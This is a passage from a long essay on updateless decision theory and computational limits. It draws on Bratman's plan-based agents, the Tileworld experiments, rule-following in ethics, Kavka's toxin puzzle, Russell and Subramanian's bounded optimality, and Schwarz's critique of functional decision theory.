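- It blocks the argument for UDT1.01 itself. That argument says that if an agent misjudges the value of running a decision rule, a trader can make a guaranteed profit by correcting the error. But the trader would have to compare present expected utility with future expected utility, which is a longer statement on a higher floor.
- A trader can move a price a long way with a tiny bet if nobody else is trading. It can therefore claim cheaply that thousands of situations have a large influence on the past, which is the kind of belief that locks in bad decisions. Diffractor suggests setting influences by auction, so that each claim would tie up real money, but has not worked out how to do it.
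- No trader can keep all the distant prices sensible. One that saves money for higher floors has little to spend on each, and one that spends heavily on distant statements may wait a very long time to get its money back. Diffractor is confident that after n days, prices can be sensible for statements up to any fixed multiple of n in length, but much longer statements require a trade-off.

An early self's beliefs about the very distant future will therefore be nearly worthless. This does little harm if the early self believes that acts in that future barely affect it, because the agent will then rely on a later self. But if the early self wrongly believes that those acts affect it a lot, the agent may keep following the early self's instructions, which are based on almost no thought.

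Demski and colleagues face a related obstacle. They treat everything the agent currently believes as its observation, so a policy has to map complete sets of beliefs to acts. But a statement listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any statement it assigns a probability to. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that extends the probabilities to these longer statements. They also propose other conditions, such as a rule from Martín Soto that an agent confident of a general claim should be equally confident of each instance, however long the instance is when written out. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT1.0 work for agents with limited computation, but have not proved it.

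## Plans, rules and dispositions as partial policies

People can plan with far fewer early beliefs than UDT1.01 needs. Someone who decides on Monday to fly home on Sunday has settled one act and left almost everything else open, including how to get to the airport. Such a plan is a partial policy, because it fixes the agent's acts at some histories and leaves the rest for later. In the five-step problem, a plan that settled 21 of the 31 decision points would leave 1,024 policies to choose from instead of about two billion.

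### How a plan limits deliberation

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an agent around partial plans. Their starting point was that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change in ways that undermine the agent's assumptions. The design, now known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), works as follows:

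1. The agent adopts partial plans. A plan to buy a book may leave open the route to the shop and the method of payment.
2. A "means-end reasoner" proposes ways to fill the gaps, at the latest when the plan would otherwise fail. An "opportunity analyser" proposes other options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
3. A compatibility filter rejects options that conflict with existing plans. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan that leaves the method of payment open.
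4. A filter override checks the same options for important problems and opportunities. If a rejected option meets one of its conditions, the agent reconsiders the intention that the option conflicts with.
5. The agent deliberates about the remaining options and adds its choice to its plans.

An override only reopens the question, so the agent may still keep its original plan.

The filter must take little computation, or it would not reduce the total. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether two activities overlap in time or space, which takes polynomial time in many cases. It may then let some conflicting options through or block some compatible ones. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the override must also take less computation than deliberation and can't perfectly predict what deliberation would conclude, since the agent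 would then not need to deliberate.

### Why plans resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future. People often lack time to deliberate when they have to act, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. Plans help with both only if they are fairly stable. Once someone has decided to fly home on Sunday, she arranges other things around the flight, such as meeting a friend that afternoon. If she reconsiders the flight, she may have to rearrange all of them.

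Suppose that reconsidering a plan takes effort equivalent to a loss of c and has probability p of leading to a better plan, with an average gain of g when it does. Reconsidering is worthwhile if pg is greater than c. For example, a theatregoer who finds that tickets cost slightly more than she expected might have chosen a concert had she known. If there is a 10 percent chance that reconsidering would change her mind, and the change would gain her 5 units, reconsidering is worthwhile only if c is less than half a unit.

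She can rarely calculate p and g without doing most of the deliberation she wants to avoid, so Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits that determine when they reconsider. He judges a habit by its long-term effects, and regards it as reasonable to follow a good habit even in some cases where reconsidering would have led to a better act.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot sent to repair a computer display. She expects to replace its picture tube and brings a new one. They call her cautious when a conflicting option makes her reconsider a plan, and bold when it does not.

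| What Rosie finds | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays, because she saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the small gain is not worth the delay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders and still replaces it | Caution doesn't pay, because nothing changes |
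| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Uses her own without reconsidering | Boldness pays |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Uses her own without reconsidering | Boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would disrupt important work | Uses her own without reconsidering | Boldness pays |

No override can get every case right. If Rosie reconsiders less often, she avoids some pointless deliberation but misses more improvements. When she misses one, she knowingly passes over an available option that deliberation would have favoured, and Bratman and colleagues think this doesn't count against her design.

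### The Tileworld experiments

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such designs. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points while avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear as it works. The agent plans to fill one hole at a time, and its override makes it consider a new hole only if it is worth at least a set number of points more than the current one. Raising this threshold makes the agent bolder. A sufficiently negative threshold makes it consider every new hole.

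This first version was not well suited to measuring the value of commitment. Pollack later wrote that the agent had very little to deliberate about, because all its goals were of one type and it earned the same score however it filled a hole.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the world and replaced the override with a timer. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent reconsidered only after completing its current plan, and other agents reconsidered at intervals in between. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

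The time planning takes also matters. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one tick, and each round of planning takes four. A bold agent that plans once arrives after 14 ticks, while a cautious agent that plans before every step arrives after 50. If planning took no time, both would arrive after ten ticks, and the cautious agent could also turn back as soon as the hole disappeared. Slow planning therefore favours boldness, unless the bold agent often arrives to find the hole gone.

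Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a richer version of the Tileworld, where the agent had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. The table compares the most and least committed agents at some of these rates. The t statistic measures the difference between their average scores relative to the variation between trials, so it shows how clear the difference is rather than how large.

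| Rate of change | t statistic | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | No |
| 3 | 3.13 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.71 | No |

The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate of change. Its advantage grew as the rate increased, peaked and then fell. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options arise and there is less time to consider them, so filtering saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. Beyond a certain point, making the agent more committed brought no further improvement.

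Pollack says her results replicate those of Kinny and Georgeff. Both experiments support commitment when deliberation takes time, but their results differ for worlds that change very quickly. Pollack's least committed agent never scored highest, although at the fastest rate of change both agents scored so poorly that comparing them is not very informative. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent could not reconsider until it had finished its plan, which may have hurt it more in a fast-changing world.

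Cariani expects a good override to work better than any timer, because it responds to what has changed rather than to how much time has passed. But he finds Pollack and Ringuette's points rule too closely tied to the Tileworld, and notes that comparing options by their overall desirability would take almost as much effort as deliberating. He proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort.

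Recent experiments with language-model agents have also produced mixed results on how often to replan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of agent on 3,044 questions, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, that required looking up several facts. One type planned every step in advance and replanned only when a step failed, while the other chose one step at a time. The researchers found no evidence that either type was more accurate, but the step-by-step type processed two to three times as much text. They limit this conclusion to well-defined tasks in stable settings.

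*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) found that in the survival game Crafter, planning at intervals worked better than planning before every act or never planning. Constant replanning can make an agent switch between goals and retrace its steps, so it may do harm even when the game waits for the agent to think. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a contrary result on a set of simulated tasks, where updating the plan every five steps instead of every step cut the success rate by 14.96 percent. However, that agent had trained with a method that updates the plan at every step, so the test may have favoured frequent updates.

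### Rules as coarse policies

A plan doesn't specify an act for every history, whereas a rule covers many histories by treating them alike. If a rule sorts N histories into m categories and assigns one act to each category, there are |A|^m possible rules instead of |A|^N policies. The table shows the effect with two acts and two observations.

| What the rule takes into account | Categories, five steps | Rules, five steps | Categories, ten steps | Rules, ten steps |
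|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 31 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 1,023 | 9.0 × 10^307 |
| The step and the latest observation | 9 | 512 | 19 | 524,288 |
| The step only | 5 | 32 | 10 | 1,024 |
| The latest observation only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This saving depends on fixing the categories in advance. With two acts, every policy is a rule with two categories, one for the histories where it prescribes the first act and one for the rest. An agent free to choose both the categories and the acts would therefore face the original problem.

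The categories also determine how good the best rule can be. In the coin problem, where the agent's answers on heads and tails must match, a rule that ignores the coin leaves only two options, naming $10 or $20, and the agent easily finds the better one. In the numbered-copies problem, a rule that ignores the number makes both copies choose the same letter, so they win nothing.

Even in an ordinary environment, following a rule can lead to worse results. In the umbrella example, always carrying loses 0.6 more on average than following the forecast, so it makes sense only if checking the forecast would itself lose more than 0.6. Finding the best rule may also be hard when there are many categories, as it is for a forgetful agent.

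Moral philosophers have long debated whether someone who adopts a rule for its good consequences should follow it when breaking it would be better. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguished two views of rules. On the "summary" view, a rule records which acts have usually turned out best, so anyone may check whether it suits the present case. On the "practice" view, rules define an activity. A baseball player cannot ask for a fourth strike because it would be best overall, since there would then be no such thing as striking out. Rawls thought promises were similar, because a promise would be pointless if its maker could still do whatever seemed best at the time.

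J. J. C. Smart objected that a person who cares about consequences has no good reason to obey a rule when she can see that breaking it would be better. In an example Bratman uses, someone on a desert island has made a promise to a dying person, and breaking the promise would have the best results. Smart called following the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes two levels of moral reasoning. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have learned thoroughly. At the critical level, they choose those principles and settle conflicts between them by considering consequences in full. Hare imagines an archangel with unlimited knowledge and powers of thought, who would need only the critical level. Human beings lack time and information and tend to deceive themselves in their own favour, so they also need the simple principles,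 which serve as coarse policies because people can't compute more detailed ones.

### Dispositions that others can detect

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier gives a different reason for fixing one's conduct in advance. He compares two dispositions in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that benefits her most given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too.

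Suppose each player receives 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and her victim 0. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward maximiser succeeds in exploiting a constrained one with probability q. In all other cases, both defect. If a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers, the expected payoffs are

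Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained disposition is better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. When half the population has it, p must be more than three times q. In that population, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.45 and straightforward maximisers average 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, straightforward maximisers average more.

Gauthier's agents choose between two dispositions instead of planning for every encounter, so they also have very few options to compare. But being constrained is advantageous because other people can detect the disposition, which makes the environment policy-dependent, and not because it saves computation.

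Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" applies a similar idea to one person over time. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out, even if she would act differently were she deciding afresh at a later point. McClennen thinks of this as coordination between her earlier and later selves.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the agent gets the whole benefit of such a commitment before having to act on it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money is in your account the next morning. You are then free to change your mind and keep the money.

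You could easily form the intention to drink if you were allowed to arrange a penalty for not drinking, but the contract rules this out, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. In the afternoon you will know whether you have the money, and drinking can't affect it. If you foresee that you will therefore refuse, you do not intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

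Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Passing the scan and then drinking is worth $990,000, while failing it and refusing is worth nothing. But in the afternoon, drinking is worth $10,000 less than refusing, whether or not you have the money. If the scanner accurately detects what you would do, it works like the predictor in Parfit's Hitchhiker, and an updateless agent drinks. Kavka's version fits that comparison less closely, because you might sincerely intend to drink and later change your mind for a reason you did not foresee. In McClennen's version, the machine closes this gap by also testing whether you can carry out the plan.

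The different kinds of commitment give different advice:

- An IRMA agent that already planned to drink would filter out refusing, unless its override reacted. A sensible override would react to the prospect of a day's needless illness, which takes almost no effort to notice. An agent that knew this would not expect to drink, so it would fail the scan.
- The rule "always carry out your intentions" requires drinking. On Rawls's summary view, you may see that the rule does not suit this case. His practice view gives the rule little support here, because the contract expressly allows you to change your mind. An archangel who judged each act separately by its consequences would refuse, and would go without the million.
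- Gauthier's constrained maximisation, as I described it above, concerns cooperation with others, but he extended its reasoning to intentions.
- A resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the million and drinks.

Gauthier argues that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. The drinker ends the day ill but a millionaire, and so better off than if they had never formed the intention. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* replies that an act does not become rational just because the intention to do it was rational. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's answers.

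### Acting against a judgement already made

Saving deliberation can justify not reconsidering a plan, but it does not by itself justify carrying out a plan that one has already judged to be worse, so it can't settle this dispute. Reconsidering is worthwhile when pg is greater than c, so a high c is a good reason not to reopen a question. But someone who has concluded that refusing is better has already spent that effort, and drinking will not recover it. They now only have to compare a day of illness with a painless afternoon.

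McClennen argued that Bratman's own view supports drinking the toxin. Bratman judges habits of reconsideration by their long-term effects, which include the benefits of coordination and savings in deliberation. A habit of sticking to one's plans would earn the million, so by that standard it seems reasonable to have the habit and to act on it.

Bratman agrees that coordination matters. If a friend knows that you rarely reconsider your appointments, she will be more willing to make plans with you. But he applies this argument only when habit determines whether a person reconsiders. If it is obvious to someone that she would do better to abandon her plan, even allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering, she should reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. Refusing to reconsider would repeat the mistake Smart described, with a habit in place of a rule, so Bratman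 would not drink the toxin.

Bratman's later work also considers temptation, where sticking to a plan seems more sensible. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects two simpler views. "Resolution" does not let people respond to a new ranking of their options, and "sophistication" can't explain why they should sometimes keep to a plan despite such a ranking. Bratman's alternative depends roughly on whether the person would later be glad to have kept to the plan and would regret having abandoned it. Someone who has resolved to stop at one beer so that she can read after dinner may want a second, but she will later be glad if she refused. Someone who drinks the toxin has no reason to be glad afterwards, because the money was already in the bank before she drank it.

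Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), focuses on resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. He notes that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. Someone who resolved to have only one beer, for example, may think a second is a good idea by the time it arrives. People who reconsider at that point are likely to decide badly, so Holton thinks it can be rational to keep a resolution by not reconsidering it. He distinguishes this from keeping a resolution after reconsidering it and deciding it is a mistake.

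On this account, someone who never reopened the question of the toxin could drink it without acting against her present judgement. But she lacks the usual reason to distrust that judgement. The second beer distorts the drinker's view of her evening, whereas someone facing the toxin is right that drinking it will gain her nothing more.

Bratman allows an exception for people who design artificial agents. A designer can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, without justifying each act to herself. Bratman accepts that McClennen may be right about some of these cases, and that the best design might then be resolute. Such a machine would drink the toxin and collect the million. Bratman would not recommend the same strategy to a person who reflects on each act.

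## Does intractability count against updatelessness as a standard?

Bratman is willing to judge a machine by its design and a person by each act she reflects on. An updateless standard treats both alike. The correct act for any agent is the one that the best policy by its prior prescribes, however long that policy would take to find. An objector can argue from this as follows:

1. A standard of rational choice can require of an agent only what the agent can do.
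2. No agent with limited computing power can find the policy that is best by its prior.
3. So rationality does not require such an agent to do what that policy prescribes.

Philosophers call the opening principle "ought implies can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates it with Beth, who finds a ten-ton truck pinning Abe to the ground. She can't lift the truck, so she seems to have no duty to lift it, though she may have a duty to phone for help.

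The principle is less secure for standards of thought. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that evidence can justify a belief that a person is unable to form. A mother may be psychologically unable to weigh the evidence that her son is guilty of a crime, but her evidence still supports believing that he is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this example persuasive but doubts that it carries over to morality or rational action.

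### Performing an act and identifying it

Unlike Beth, someone in front of a safe with a million possible codes can enter the right one, though she doesn't know which one it is. An agent facing Omega's request can likewise hand over the $10 or keep it. At any one history, the updateless standard requires a single act, and the agent can perform that act even if it can't tell that the act is correct.

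Under ordinary decision theory, not knowing the code to a safe excuses a person for entering the wrong one, because the code is a fact about the world. An updateless agent need not lack any such fact. If its prior and utility function are well defined, they already determine which policy is best, and the agent only has to work out which one it is. Most theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, so they don't excuse a failure to do so. Anyone who objects that updatelessness is intractable therefore has to claim that an unfinished calculation excuses an agent just as a missing fact does. That claim is reasonable for agents with limited computing power, but it also counts against the usual theories.

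An agent's inability to carry out a whole policy can be as literal as Beth's. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. A problem with 27 steps, and two possible acts and two possible observations at each step, has 2^(2^27 − 1) policies, which is half the square of the number of programs. The computer can therefore run only a tiny fraction of the policies, even if someone else does the search. The best policy might have a program short enough to fit, but there is no guarantee that it does.

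The claim that no bounded agent can find the best policy is also too broad. The hardness results concern large classes of problems, whereas counterfactual mugging has one linked history and takes only two evaluations. An agent that can carry out both needs a reason other than limited computing power to refuse to pay Omega. At most, intractability removes the requirement to choose the best policy in environments with many interacting links.

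### Criterion and procedure

The main reply to the objector comes from a debate about act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Critics complained that nobody could live by this view, because a drowning man would die while a bystander compared the consequences of helping him and leaving him. Calculating is also an act, so someone choosing between A and B has a third option, C, which is to calculate. Considering whether to choose A, B or C is a fourth option, and so on without end. Defenders answered that people can follow rules of thumb, but critics replied that people would still have to decide whether to follow the rule in each case.

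In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) argued that these objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A bystander who jumps in without thinking does the right thing if jumping in has the best consequences. Similarly, the best policy can determine which act is correct even if the agent chooses by regret matching, a blueprint or a simple rule. Nesov answered McAllister's worry about infinitely many maps in much the same way.

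The reply does not fully apply to updatelessness, because Bales was defending a theory of objective rightness, on which an act's actual consequences matter rather than its foreseen ones. Standards of rational choice are meant to depend on the agent's own point of view. Suppose an agent pays Omega only because the agent gives $10 to anyone who asks. It has done what the best policy prescribes, but it hardly seems to have chosen well. Distinguishing criterion from procedure therefore answers the objection to updatelessness as an account of which acts are correct, but does not settle what is rational for an agent that had no way to find out which act was correct.

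Separating the criterion from the procedure may also be awkward within ethics. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* explains that the simplest form of act-consequentialism (the family that includes act-utilitarianism) uses the same calculation as a criterion and as an everyday procedure. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker thinks consequentialists should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules, but argues that this can be problematic if rules have no part in the criterion.

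Predictors make it harder to separate the criterion from the procedure an agent uses to apply it. A predictor responds to what the agent would actually do, which depends on that procedure. Two agents that accept the same criterion but calculate differently may therefore receive different offers, so a poor procedure can worsen the agent's situation as well as its response to it.

A criterion that nobody can follow exactly may still be useful if people can measure how far they fall short of it. Bowling and colleagues could do this for limit hold'em by computing the best reply to their policy. When nobody can measure the shortfall, as with IDPP's largest road networks, the criterion defines a best policy but doesn't help people judge the policies they have.

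### Other standards that nobody can meet

A defender of updatelessness can also point out that rival standards are impossible to meet. Even consistency of belief is hard to check, since a truth table for 140 logically independent beliefs has 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the example from Christopher Cherniak, an extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years for the check. John Pollock made a similar calculation about plans. Even without counting plans for things going wrong, a person who makes 300 two-way decisions in a week has 2^300 possible plans, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

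Finding the exact best act after updating is, in general, no easier than finding the exact best policy. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program that always finds the right move may take 10^50 times too long to do so. If an agent's inability to meet a requirement cancels it, then inability cancels both the updateless requirement and the requirement to maximise expected utility after updating.

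The objector may answer that the updateless requirement is much further out of reach. If Pollock's planner also receives one of two observations after each decision, the number of policies is about 2^(2^300). A predictor can also make planning provably intractable, but some ordinary planning problems are provably intractable without one. Besides, "ought implies can" applies no matter how far out of reach an act is, so Beth is no more obliged to lift ten tons than a hundred.

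A better reason to treat the two standards differently is that each observation leaves an updateful agent with less to compute, while an updateless agent in an environment with many links may still have to consider the whole tree. The updateful agent can therefore meet its own standard at late histories even if it failed at early ones. But this difference exists only in environments with links, where meeting the easier standard can mean lower expected utility under the prior.

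One could also accept that both standards are too demanding and look for a weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports that Herbert Simon wanted a theory of behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities that organisms have. He proposed that people "satisfice", which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone looking for a flat would rent the first one that met their minimum requirements. But working out what counts as good enough may take as much effort as finding the best option.

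Cherniak required only that an agent sometimes eliminate some of its inconsistencies. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that such conditions are too weak to describe an agent at all. Someone who corrected a few inconsistencies every Tuesday and ignored them for the rest of the week would meet Cherniak's condition. A requirement to sometimes follow the best policy would be just as weak.

### Ranking programs instead of acts

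I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard for limited agents in 1971. He distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary expected utility maximisation, from type II rationality, which also accounts for the time and effort spent deliberating. A chess player with type II rationality would examine whichever lines of play led to the best move she could find within the time limit. But identifying those lines may take more calculation than the chess itself. Russell and Subramanian argue that this difficulty can't be resolved one decision at a time.

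Their own standard is bounded optimality, which ranks the programs that a given machine can run. If M is the machine, L_M is the set of its programs and p(E) is the probability of environment E, the bounded-optimal program is the l in L_M that maximises

V(l) = Σ_E p(E) · U(what happens when M runs l in E)

The standard automatically accounts for thinking time, because the environment carries on while the program runs. It also satisfies "ought implies can" in one sense: if the set of programs is finite, some program on the machine attains the maximum.

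An example based on their numbers shows how the ranking works. A machine has three ways of choosing an act, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce acts worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline will arrive at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine earns nothing if it has not finished by then. On average, running only the 5-second method earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, running only the 7-second method earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and running only the 2-second method earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. No sequence of the three does better than 0.25. If the deadline comes after eight seconds, the machine would have earned more with the 7-second method, but the program that runs only the 5-second method is still bounded-optimal.

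The ranking is therefore made from before the inputs arrive, like the ranking of maps in UDT1.1.

| Standard | What it ranks | How it treats computation |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful choice | Acts, given what the agent has observed | Ignores it |
| UDT1.1 | Policies, by the prior | Ignores it |
| Type II rationality | Ways of deliberating about one decision | Counts it, except for the work of choosing how to deliberate |
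| Bounded optimality | Programs for one machine, by a distribution over environments | Counts all the work the machine does |

Russell and Subramanian's environments respond only to an agent's acts, so conditioning on observations and choosing a whole policy lead to the same behaviour. If we add a predictor that reads the program, the two methods lead to different behaviour, and their formula ranks the updateless agent higher, although they did not set out to defend updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, a program that pays is worth $45 and one that refuses is worth nothing, as long as the distribution over environments still gives both sides of the coin an even chance.

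Bounded optimality can also disagree with UDT1.1. Suppose a program needs extra code to recognise and evaluate Omega's offer, and refuses to pay without it. Suppose also that the memory this code takes up could earn a cent elsewhere. If the probability of a mugging is one in a thousand, the code is worth 4.5 cents in advance, so the best program includes it. If the probability is one in a million, the code is worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so the best program leaves it out and refuses to pay.

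Limited computing power can change which policies are stable. When two players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which both mostly cooperate.

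### The designer's search

When we choose which program to build, it makes sense to judge each candidate over all the inputs it might receive. These results support updatelessness to that extent, but they do not show that the finished machine, or a person, should judge each act in that way. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as a description of the designer's problem, and the program need not represent that function.

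Bounded optimality does not remove the search either, because someone still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to announce the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. They prove optimality only for simple agents, such as a mail sorter that runs a fixed sequence of decision methods. If an agent designs its own successor, as in UDT2, the agent must again do the search itself.

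They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which a program is good enough if it would match every rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) describes this as more robust and tractable. But a fixed factor does little for an exhaustive search over policies. With two acts and two observations, extending the search from five steps to six would require a machine about four billion times as fast, and extending it to seven would require another factor of 2^64.

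Moving the search to the designer can still save computation. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, compares systems by what they achieve with each amount of work, and notes that the products of earlier work can greatly reduce the work needed for later tasks. A chess endgame table, for example, takes a great deal of computation to build and very little to consult. Similarly, a designer who finds a good policy in advance may spare thousands of copies of an agent from repeating the search. The saving depends on the designer having time to search and a good idea of what the agent will encounter.

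### When a closer approximation is worse

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an ideal is out of reach, getting as close to it as possible can be a mistake. Economists had derived a set of conditions that together make an economy efficient, such as prices equal to marginal costs. They proved that if something prevents one of the conditions from holding, satisfying the others is in general no longer desirable. Wiens (2019) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that this "theory of second best" affects which abstract principles we ought to adopt. Many philosophers had thought that it mattered only for designing institutions.

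The coin problem with $10 and $20 has this structure. The best policy names $20 on both heads and tails. Suppose a fault in the agent makes it name $10 on tails. It then earns nothing if it names $20 on heads, as the best policy prescribes, and $10 if it names $10 on heads too. So "do what the best policy prescribes for your history" is bad advice to an agent that will not follow the policy on other histories. To give useful advice, UDT1.1 has to be restricted to policies that the agent can carry out, which makes it much more like bounded optimality.

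Considering some links and missing others can also be worse than ignoring them all. Suppose Omega and No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega, are equally likely. Refusing is then worth $50 and paying $22.50. An updateful agent refuses. An agent that knows how Omega rewards payment but hasn't thought of No-mega pays, and loses more than half the available value. Unsafe re-solving in poker can backfire in a similar way.

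Getting closer to some ideals is beneficial even for people who never reach them. One example is coherence, the requirement that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) holds that anyone who proposes an ideal of rationality must explain why imperfect thinkers benefit from approximating it. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, her answer is that some small move towards coherence is always guaranteed to make a person's beliefs more accurate and reduce the losses a bookmaker can force on them.

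For example, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so if she buys both she is certain to lose 20 cents. Lowering both probabilities to 0.55 halves the loss. It also makes her more accurate whether or not it rains, because the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505. But not every move towards coherence makes her more accurate. If she lowers only the probability of rain, to 0.35, her probabilities sum to 0.95, which is closer to coherence, but her error rises to about 0.78 if it rains.

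Staffel also found that different ways of measuring distance from coherence can rank the same beliefs differently. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* argues that second-best problems arise in some Bayesian settings, so even coherence may not always be safe to approximate.

Nobody has proved a comparable result for policies, and the choice of measure matters even more. The shortfall in expected utility under the prior is a better measure than the number of histories at which an agent does what the best policy prescribes. In the environment that rewards one exact policy, an agent that matches that policy at 1,022 of 1,023 histories gets nothing.

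On that measure, updateful planning approximates the updateless ideal well when the prior makes links improbable. If there is a one in a million chance of a counterfactual mugging and no other link, the shortfall is $0.000045. If muggings are common, the same planning may produce a large shortfall. An agent with limited time therefore has a good reason to plan updatefully when it has grounds to think that links are rare or weak. The fact that updateful planning takes less computation is not a good enough reason by itself.

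### Objections that would survive unlimited computing power

Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the updateless answers for a reason unrelated to how long they take to compute. His *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. An agent following functional decision theory asks what would happen if the theory itself recommended each act. In Schwarz's example, a person can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and paying would have no effect on any future blackmailer. The theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

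Defenders reply that people who refuse do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on how we measure success, and illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. In the table, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

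| When we compare the agents | Always takes only the second box | Always takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| After they see the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| After they see that the second box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Before the predictor acts | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more once the agent can see what is in them. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime should care about the bottom row, but he doesn't think that row settles what the agent should choose. He thinks a somewhat better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

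Even the engineer might not choose an updateless agent, because someone could be punishing agents for following updateless decision theory. Schwarz would rather build an agent that considers what its acts cause and cares about more than its own gain. For example, a proud person who would sooner be ruined than give in is a bad target for blackmail, and doesn't need an unusual decision theory to refuse. The agent Schwarz prefers would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

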